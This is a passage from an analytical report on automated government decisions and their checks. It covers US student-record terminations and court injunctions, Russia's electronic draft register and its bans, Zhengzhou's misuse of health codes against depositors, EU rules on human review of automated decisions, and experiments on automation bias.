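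Five weeks later, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court limited orders of this kind. The case arose from President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which three lower courts had blocked for everyone in the country. The Court held, by six votes to three, that federal judges probably have no general power to protect people who are not part of a case. The administration had argued that nationwide court orders let a single judge stop a national policy even if other judges would uphold it. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the government could now keep violating the rights of anyone who had not sued.

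The students' case shows why limiting court orders to the plaintiffs matters for mass enforcement. If the hundred or so lawsuits had covered 1,000 students in total, such orders would have left about 3,700 of the first 4,700 unprotected, so the government could have lost every case and still kept most of the terminations in place.

The government asked White to narrow his injunction because of *CASA*. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting, in Part, and Denying, in Part Motions to Stay* (2025). He pointed out that the Supreme Court had expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows broader orders. That Act lets a court postpone or set aside an agency's action, and an action it sets aside no longer applies to anyone.

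White agreed to let the government arrest a student on new information unrelated to the original termination. The appeals court then returned the case to him so he could make this change, which he did in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025). The injunction remained nationwide. In July 2026 a federal court in California declined to dismiss students' challenge to the policy, according to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026).

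Judges still use the Act to stop policies for everyone. In November 2026 Judge Dennis Saylor struck down a rule that would have limited foreign students' stays to four years, according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge*. Homeland Security had published the rule in July, so universities and unions could sue in August and Saylor could block it in September, before it took effect. Nobody could challenge the student records initiative that early, because it was unwritten and students discovered it only when their records changed.

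*CASA* also left class actions available, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Class actions suited the students because the same policy had affected them all, and some students filed them in April 2025. But a judge must first decide that the claims have enough in common and that the named plaintiffs can represent the others. This can take time, although judges sometimes protect a proposed class in the meantime.

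In immigration cases, a federal statute also restricts injunctions that would stop officials from applying certain deportation laws to a whole group. The government raised this against White's order, but he did not need to decide the issue once he had narrowed the ban on arrests. Even a successful class action may protect fewer people than intended. In March 2026 an appeals court limited a nationwide ruling on immigration detention to part of California, according to NTD's *US Appeals Court Blocks Judge’s Rulings Against Trump Immigration Detention Policy* (2026).

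Organisations can help fill the gap, as campaign groups did in the Dutch SyRI case. The Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration, an association of university leaders, challenged both the visa revocations and the SEVIS terminations. The government argued that courts cannot review the revocations. Judge Patti Saris disagreed and let most of the case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*.

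### The watchdogs inside government

Courts learned how the initiative worked only after students sued and a judge questioned an official. An internal watchdog can ask for an agency's files without waiting for a lawsuit, and can examine the cases of people who never complain. Several of these watchdogs lost their leaders or staff in the months around the terminations.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within. They included the State Department's inspector general but not Homeland Security's. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, which he had not done. The administration argued that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will.

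That September, Reyes, the judge in Patel's case, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice requirement gives Congress time to object, but it does not stop a determined president from removing an inspector general.

On 21 March, around the time the database search began, Homeland Security moved to cut almost all the staff of three oversight offices. One investigated civil rights complaints about the department, and the other two were ombudsmen for immigration detention and for applications such as work permits. The department said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. Campaign groups sued, arguing that the department could not abolish offices that Congress had created. The department then said it would keep them and fill the posts needed for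 their legal duties.

These offices might not have prevented the terminations even at full strength. They could recommend changes but not order them, and their investigations often took months, while the division chief needed 15 minutes. They would have been more useful afterwards, for instance in finding out how many of the 3,000 revoked visas belonged to people whose charges had been dismissed.

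The president has also gained control over bodies that Congress meant to be independent. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let him keep two board members out of office while they challenged their dismissals, and that December an appeals court ruled against both of them. The same month, the Supreme Court heard arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter* about whether Congress may protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal. The administration argues that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, whom voters can hold responsible for how officials use it. Critics reply that officials cannot check a president who can dismiss them for their decisions.

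One of the two dismissed members sat on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who say their agency fired them unlawfully. A Homeland Security analyst fired for refusing to put Patel's speeding case on the list might have had to appeal to that board.

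## Russia's draft register and Zhengzhou's health codes: penalties without an independent check

In spring 2025, American judges made immigration officials restore foreign students' records within weeks. That May, Russia's electronic draft register began operating nationwide. A man can lose the right to leave Russia on the day a summons appears in it. Parliament had authorised this two years earlier, hours after seeing the text, and complaints go to a board that includes the military. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a COVID app, without legal authority, to stop people protesting over frozen savings. Online complaints exposed them, and the Communist Party's own disciplinary body punished them.

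### Where the register gets its data

Russia conscripts men aged 18 to 30 for a year of military service. A summons used to take effect only when the man signed for it, so he could put off the draft by not answering the door. An April 2023 law gave electronic notices the same force as paper ones and made citizens responsible for checking for them, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s lower house backs digital draft notices, legal consequences for evading mobilisation* (2023) reported.

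Many state bodies have to supply the register with data. The Interior Ministry reports changes of address, new citizenships and criminal records, the tax service reports changes in civil status such as marriages, and courts report sentences. Universities, schools and employers report who studies or works there, regional governments pass on health information, and the Central Election Commission supplies the electoral roll. The register also holds tax filings and pension records, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025).

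None of this requires the man's consent, and an enlistment office can use the data to register someone who has never come in. *Electronic military register*, a guide by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), reports that border officers also check for summonses and that the enlistment office automatically receives data on people entering Russia.

### From summons to ban

An electronic summons counts as served as soon as it reaches a man's account on Gosuslugi, the state services portal, whether or not he reads it. If he has no account, it counts as served seven days after it appears in the register. Deleting the app does not prevent service, as a military lawyer explains in Klerk.ru's *Ограничения за неявку по повестке*.

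The original law banned a man from leaving the country once his summons counted as served. The ban now starts on the day the summons appears in the register, so a man without an account can lose the right to leave a week before the law treats him as notified.

Suppose a summons appears on 1 October and tells a man to report on 20 October:

| Date | What happens | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | He may no longer leave Russia | The summons appears in the register |
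| 1 October, or 8 October if he has no account | The summons counts as served, and an automatic warning of further bans follows within a day | The summons reaches his account, or seven days pass |
| 20 October | He is due at the enlistment office | The date in the summons |
| After 9 November | Six more bans begin | The register shows that he did not come |

The six later bans stop him from registering as a sole trader, registering as self-employed for tax, registering property, driving, registering a vehicle and taking out a loan. Regional governments may also withhold local benefits.

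The law describes the bans as temporary measures to make people attend. This is partly accurate, because a man can end them by reporting, after which the register is supposed to lift them within a day. But a conscript who reports may be sent into the army, and he may have good grounds for disputing that he should serve. The travel ban also applies to people who have not missed an appointment. Someone who intends to report on 20 October still cannot go abroad on 2 October.

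### Who decides, and who hears a complaint

Software generates the decision to impose each ban, and a military commissar, the head of an enlistment office, signs it electronically. The provision on these bans requires only the signature and does not require him to look into the man's circumstances first. Whether the bans are fully automated therefore depends on what commissars do before they sign. In New South Wales, by contrast, the statute required an official to be "satisfied" about each debtor, so the automated seizures from bank accounts were unlawful.

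The later bans apply only to a man who stayed away without a valid reason. Valid reasons include illness and a close relative's funeral, but he must have documents to prove them. The register's data will seldom show that he was at a funeral, so the software is likely to treat him as having no excuse until he sends the proof.

Other agencies then carry out the bans. For driving, МВД России's *Об утверждении Порядка ограничения права на управление транспортными средствами* (2023), an Interior Ministry order, requires the restriction to be entered in the traffic police database within a day, either by an officer or automatically. The order gives the officer no power to question the restriction.

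A man can complain about a ban through Gosuslugi or at a public service centre. His complaint goes to the regional draft board, which the governor chairs. The deputy chair is a military commissar, from the same service that imposed the ban. The board has five days to decide, or seven if the complaint came through a service centre. It accepts new documents and can cancel the ban, so on paper this appeal is better than the one South African grant applicants had, but it is much less independent.

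The complaint rules, as enacted in 2023, do not suspend a ban while the board considers a man's complaint. He can also go to court, which suspends the board's decision until the court's ruling takes effect. But if the board has rejected his complaint, suspending that decision seems to leave the ban in place.

A court could correct a factual mistake, such as a summons addressed to the wrong person. If the facts are right, it has fewer grounds for lifting the ban, because the law itself imposes it. The Hague court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to strike down the legal basis of the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, but Russia has not been a party to the convention since September 2022.

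### A law passed in hours

The amendments that created the register appeared hours before the Duma, Russia's lower house, voted on them on 11 April 2023. Oleg Mikhailov, a Communist politician from the Komi region, objected that the Duma had broken its procedures, according to 7x7's *A communist from Komi says that the law allowing for the electronic* (2023). President Putin signed the law three days after the vote, as Michigan Public's *Putin signs a tough new military draft law* (2023) reported.

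Legislators who have a few weeks with a bill can ask how often the underlying data is wrong, or whether a taxi driver should lose his livelihood over a notice he never saw. They can also call witnesses and amend the text. They cannot do this in a matter of hours, and once the vote is over, the government can answer objections by pointing to the law.

Australians could defeat Robodebt in court because Parliament had never authorised it. The Russian bans could not be challenged on that ground because the Duma had voted for them. For the first few years, the main obstacle to the bans was faulty technology.

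### How much of it worked by late 2026

The register started as a test in three regions. In May 2025 the words "test mode" disappeared from its website, according to The New Times' *The electronic summons registry canceled the test mode* (2025), although a later report puts the full launch in March 2026. The autumn 2025 draft called up 135,000 men. In The Moscow Times' *Russia's Fall Draft to Use Digital-Only Summons in Moscow* (2025), senior military official Yevgeny Burdinsky said that Moscow and three other regions would send summonses only electronically. Since January 2026 Russia has conscripted men all year round, so a summons can arrive at any time.

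Enforcement lagged behind. One man who had moved abroad without leaving the military register received a notice of restrictions in November 2025 but found he could still take out loans. The lawyer Artem Klyga said nobody had explained how the bans would be activated, according to Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025).

The first known package of bans became public in March 2026. In November 2025, a man in Kaliningrad had ignored an electronic summons that asked him only to update his details. Twenty days after the missed appointment, the register automatically imposed five of the six later bans, all except the one on borrowing. The Movement of Conscientious Objectors, a rights group that obtained the document, did not assume that the tax service, the property registry and the traffic police would act on the bans. It also found that the register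 still had no working connection to private banks, according to Meduza's *В России начали накладывать «пакетные» ограничения на призывников через реестр повесток* (2026).

The travel ban has had the clearest effect. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave the country contacted Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"), a project that helps men avoid the draft. Fifty had got out and 23 had not, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026). Of the 11 men who reported trying to leave through Belarus, seven failed. Men who have trouble at the border are probably more likely to contact the project, so the share of all departing conscripts who are stopped may be lower than these figures suggest.

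Some bans appeared only while the man was at passport control. 24 Канал's *Ловушка на границе* (2026) reports that border officers also stopped men who had received no summons. Some of these cases may be errors. In others, the register may have contained an unread summons, which is enough for a ban.

At least one case looks like a mistake. On 2 September 2026, border officers at Krasnodar airport held a 24-year-old reservist for almost an hour and then refused to let him leave Russia. He had finished his military service in 2024. The register listed him as having ignored a summons in November 2025, but he says he went and that staff pasted a mobilisation order into his military ID during the visit. The automatic travel ban is supposed to apply only to men liable for conscription, not to reservists. The Insider's *Военкомат впервые ограничил выезд из России запаснику из-за статуса «не явился»*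 reports that Idite Lesom warned against drawing conclusions about all reservists from one case. In an earlier incident, the register showed a travel ban and other restrictions after an electronic summons, but the enlistment office said it had sent no summons and called the entry a "system error".

Enforcement seems to have widened at the end of November. On the morning of the 30th alone, dozens of people contacted the Movement of Conscientious Objectors about new restrictions, some over appointments they had missed as far back as January. *Военкоматы стали чаще вводить ограничения за неявку по электронным повесткам* (2026), a post on the accounting site Klerk.ru, relays these reports and describes a reservist who was notified of restrictions that nobody had approved and whose driving licence was still valid. Lifting a ban reportedly takes one to two weeks, although the law allows only one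 day.

By December 2026, the register was producing bans in many regions and border officers were enforcing at least some of them. It is less clear how consistently the traffic police, the property registry and the banks enforce the rest. Almost all the evidence comes from rights groups and the men who contact them, so nobody outside the government can say how many bans there are or how many are mistaken.

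### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the pandemic, a Chinese phone app gave each person a coloured health code, which determined whether they could enter public places and use services. Red was only for people infected with the coronavirus and their close contacts, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. People scanned QR codes posted at places such as stations and shopping centres. Anyone with a red health code could not use public transport and had to stay where they were.

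In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money, after a shareholder suspected of a serious financial crime had fled. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand answers from regulators. In June their health codes began to turn red, although they said they had come from areas with little COVID. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes how some arrived by train with green codes, which turned red when they scanned the QR code at the station's south exit, and they could not leave the station.

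The city's investigators counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, so about two-thirds were restricted elsewhere, before they could join a protest.

The investigators attributed the decision to two senior members of the city's COVID command. Feng Xianbin was deputy head of the local Party committee for politics and law, and Zhang Linlin led the city's Communist Youth League. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that they instructed three others to carry it out. The journalist Phoebe Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the two were responsible for "social control" within the command.

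The depositors exposed the scheme themselves by complaining online and to journalists. Their posts went viral, and the city's discipline authorities announced an investigation on 17 June. Five days later, the authorities said they had punished five people, four of them officials, for abusing their power, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. China Daily also reported that Lei Zhenglong of the National Health Commission then said health codes should be used only to control the epidemic.

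This correction came faster than any by a tribunal or ombudsman in the Australian and Dutch cases, but some depositors' codes turned red again in early July. According to *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022), an article for the business news service Yicai, an official on the city's hotline confirmed that the authorities had received such reports. Several thousand depositors later gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where, Thornton writes, police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

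Party discipline is also a narrow check. The deputy head of the Party committee ordered the red codes, and the commission that investigated him belonged to the same city Party organisation as the committee. The commission could punish individuals for embarrassing the government, but depositors could not require it to investigate or to explain the new red codes in July.

### False entries and lawful bans

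The Zhengzhou officials changed the data about particular people but kept the rule that a red code meant infection or close contact, and the barriers then worked as designed. Because the rule was public, the depositors could show that someone had broken it, and a national health official could agree with them without criticising the health codes as such. If the app had recorded who changed each code and why, and someone outside the city government had been able to read that record, 1,317 changes without a positive test or a known contact would have been easy to spot.

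Such a record would do little to help a Russian conscript who ignored a genuine summons. The register's entry about him is true and the law prescribes the ban, so he can object only to the law itself. He would need a court to strike it down or the legislature to change it.

The reservist in Krasnodar had more in common with the depositors. If his account is right, the entry about him was false, and the border officers acted on it as they would on a true one. He also had evidence from outside the register: the mobilisation order pasted into his military ID. But more than a thousand depositors had the same problem at the same time, and the Chinese press reported it. The reservist complained alone through Gosuslugi, and he could not download the document from the register with the number of the decision he was challenging.

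## European rules that require a human decision, and whether human review works

EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and regulators disregard human involvement that is only a formality. A Russian military commissar may sign a ban generated by the draft register without first looking into the man's circumstances, but in the EU the decision would still count as automated.

Many governments rely on a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a decision or can change it before it takes effect. This safeguard is popular partly because an agency can add a reviewer without replacing its software. But it works only if the reviewer notices the software's mistakes and corrects them, and several experiments have cast doubt on how often people do.

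### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how companies and most public bodies in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a finding of benefit fraud would. The article applies to simple if-then rules as well as AI, so it would have covered a European version of Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS.

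There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 22 does not expressly give these rights under the third exception, the one governments use. The regulation's preamble says that the safeguards should include human intervention, but a preamble is not binding.

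A government can therefore exempt its own agencies by passing a law, and several have. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions needed for a public task, provided they do not use profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter, allowing a fully automated decision only where other legislation permits it and the official would have had no discretion. The no-discretion condition would have ruled out Australia's automatic job-seeker cancellations once Parliament had changed "must" to "may".

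The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, covers police and prosecutors when they investigate crime. Its Article 11 contains a ban similar to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, but police cannot rely on a contract or consent as an exception. They need a law that authorises the automated decision and at least lets the person obtain human intervention. On this point the directive protects a suspect better than Article 22 protects someone dealing with a tax office.

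Article 22 is worded as a right, but in 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read it as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they don't invoke it. The lawyer Thomas Helbing reads it the same way in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, because organisations could otherwise count on people not knowing about it. When the Dutch data protection authority surveyed people in the Netherlands, almost 40% were unaware that they could demand a human's involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

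### When a score is already the decision

The Court's 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

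The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court handling the case had said that a low score led to a refusal in almost every instance. On SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could have replied that it had made no decision.

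This could matter for governments too, because many agencies use software to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch government told Parliament that it considers such risk selection to fall outside Article 22 if the person faces consequences only after meaningful human handling (Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette). In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority accepted in its advice that agencies could select people this way without specific legislation, but said they must first investigate the risk of discrimination and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

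By this standard, Article 22 might not have stopped the risk model in the childcare benefits scandal, since officials checked the selected applications by hand. The *SCHUFA* ruling now lets parents in that position argue that officials relied so heavily on the model's selection that it was the real decision. They would need evidence of how often officials departed from it. The Hague court that struck down SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, avoided this difficulty by relying on the right to private life.

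### The right to an explanation

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

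The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a form she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The agency could instead tell her, for example, to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

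With this kind of explanation, Deanna Amato would have known which payslips she needed to dispute her Robodebt. The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 draft guidelines for organisations distinguish a general explanation of the decision-making process from a specific explanation of one person's result, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

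### Checking matches between passengers and suspects

The clearest official evidence that human review can catch errors comes from air travel. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each country. Software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria, such as travel patterns typical of drug couriers. The unit must review every match by hand before passing it on, and police may not take a decision that harms someone based only on the automated result.

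The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged these rules. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the software had identified. Without the review, those people would have been passed to the police by mistake.

Because of these errors, the Court required member states to give reviewers clear, objective criteria for telling a real match from a false one. The units must also keep records so that others can check their work. If the human review and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the human review. The Court also barred self-learning systems that change their screening criteria without human review, because reviewers and passengers might be unable to find out why such a system had picked someone.

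The rejection rate shows that reviewers were not approving every match, but it does not show how many of the remaining matches were correct or how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced the largest penalty so far under Article 22, a fine of €824,990,000 on a private company, Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and 171 French drivers had complained about it. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority found that it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

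Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, which also cut off a driver's income from Uber.

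The decision rests on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case. It therefore did not have to settle how much human involvement would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to that question in an earlier case. In April 2023 it rejected Uber's argument that it had a human in the loop, finding on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

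The most detailed account of what would be enough is guidance, not law. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft it put out for consultation in March 2025, asks the following of an organisation:

- Reviewers can take into account facts that the software does not have, and can contact the person concerned if something looks odd. A protected home address might appear to the software as a suspicious blank.
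- They understand roughly how the system reaches its results and how often it is wrong.
- They have enough time. The draft sets no minimum, because a decision with serious consequences needs longer, but it warns against daily quotas.
- They may overrule the system, do so when necessary, and do not suffer for it.

The final version followed in July and covers the same factors, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Few of the reviewers in the earlier cases would meet this standard. The American official who ended hundreds of students' records in 15 minutes did not take enough time, and Australian aged-care assessors had no power to override their tool.

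### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human made the decision. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

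A stricter rule applies when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers who consider a second check disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to use such systems.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits, so it would probably have covered the self-learning risk model used on Dutch parents. But its preamble says the systems tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings are not high-risk law enforcement systems. The preamble also excludes software that only follows rules written by people from the definition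 of AI. Robodebt and MiDAS worked that way, so Article 14 would not have helped their victims.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Systems built into products have until August 2028.

The EU has also considered loosening Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October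 2026, and that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general ban now applies only to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Organisations may automate other decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer a human review on request. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a company can now justify an automated decision by its own "legitimate interests", which EU law does not allow. The law firm adds that Uber's process might still have been illegal in Britain.

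| Rule | What it applies to | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Must make the decision, unless a contract, consent or a law allows automation |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | The same kind of decision by police and prosecutors, if it harms or significantly affects someone | Must make the decision, unless a law allows automation and lets the person obtain human intervention |
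| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | High-risk AI systems | Must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system |
| British rule since the 2025 Act | Significant decisions | Must make the decision if it uses sensitive data, with some exceptions; otherwise reviews it if the person asks |

The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful. A government could use this power to raise the standard, or to declare that a quick glance is enough for its own agencies.

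Having a human review decisions after they are made, instead of before, lets reviewers spend their time on cases where somebody has complained rather than on thousands of routine ones. But this turns the safeguard into a kind of appeal, with the same weakness as appeals in Michigan, where most people accused of fraud never appealed.

### Green's argument against human oversight

All these rules assume that human review improves decisions. The American researcher Ben Green questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the software, and others add conditions meant to make the oversight meaningful, such as training or explanations of the output.

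Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies require. People defer to software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and explanations have not reliably helped. He also argues that the policies make it easier to introduce software that nobody should be using, because they promise protection that officials cannot deliver. When something goes wrong, he says, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official who approved the result.

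He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

The strength of his case depends on how general the failure is. Police trials of live facial recognition in London provide mixed evidence. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged each match before police stopped anyone. The researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray could analyse 42 matches from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Police lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites this as an example of automation bias, since officers accepted about three times as many matches as proved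 correct. But if all 16 rejections were right, the officers still caught 16 of the 30 known errors, a little over half.

### What the experiments found

In a University of Washington experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally well qualified, and their names and group memberships indicated their race. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

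Because the candidates were equally qualified, nothing in an individual application showed that the AI's choice was wrong. A participant could have noticed the bias only by comparing many cases. An official who reviews one fraud alert at a time has the same problem, because each alert about a foreign parent may look reasonable on its own.

The participants in that study were not professional recruiters, but experience may not help much. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, professionals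 said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

Officials may also use accurate advice badly. Green and his colleague Yiling Chen had 2,140 members of the public act as judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, or as officials deciding on government loans for home improvements. Some saw a computer's risk score. Their *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) found that the scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also made them more cautious about lending, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. An official reviewing a fraud score might similarly give too much weight to catching fraud and too little to the harm of accusing an honest person.

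Some evidence suggests that people do not trust algorithms more than human experts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract not to renew, and received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports that they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The scandal may have made the civil servants warier of algorithms, but the result was the same in the two earlier experiments, which had 605 and 904 participants.

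This result is compatible with the others, because people may defer to advice from any source that seems to know more than they do. If so, having a colleague write the recommendation would not solve the problem. Adding a second reviewer may not solve it either. In simulated flight tasks, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow a faulty automated instruction. Training on automation bias reduced such mistakes, but not the failure to notice problems that the system had missed. The AI Act's two-person rule requires each person to verify a match separately, which may work better than asking a pair to agree, but the uncertainty is a reason to test the rule before relying on it.

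### When review can work

Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad working conditions. They say reviewers can do the job if they have time, independent information, authority to overrule the software, and no reason to fear doing so. Some evidence supports each of these four requirements, but its quality varies a great deal.

The best-supported finding is that human review works better when reviewers have information independent of the software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, with help from a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions made with right and wrong scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although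 nobody had told them about the fault and they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule some recommendations. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the danger themselves. The study is stronger evidence than a simulation because it examined real cases, though they all came from one office.

The Australian job-seeker penalties fit the same pattern, since officers rejected many of the providers' reports after speaking to the job seeker. In *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), Niu describes the opposite situation, in which an official sees only a record that software has selected and summarised. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it, so the official keeps the formal power to decide while the software in effect makes the decision. The argument is plausible, but its statistical support is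 weak. Niu finds that countries with more capable governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures and suggests that they may be handling failures out of public view, but they may also have fewer failures.

The evidence on giving reviewers more time comes mainly from laboratory experiments. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people given longer to decide were less influenced by an AI's suggestion. Making people think before they see the suggestion may matter as much. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that forced people to engage with the problem, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But participants disliked them, and an agency that automated to save staff time has little reason to adopt designs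 that slow its staff down.

Human reviewers need the authority to overrule a system's recommendations, but that authority achieves little by itself. Participants in the hiring and lending experiments could reject any recommendation but mostly did not.

The evidence on penalties comes mainly from interviews and documents. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they received. Counsellors could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drawing on research by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, recounts that the handbook told counsellors the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned staff in the pilot not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Fear is a convincing explanation,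 but many counsellors were also short of time, and nobody compared these offices with others where counsellors could make changes without consequences.

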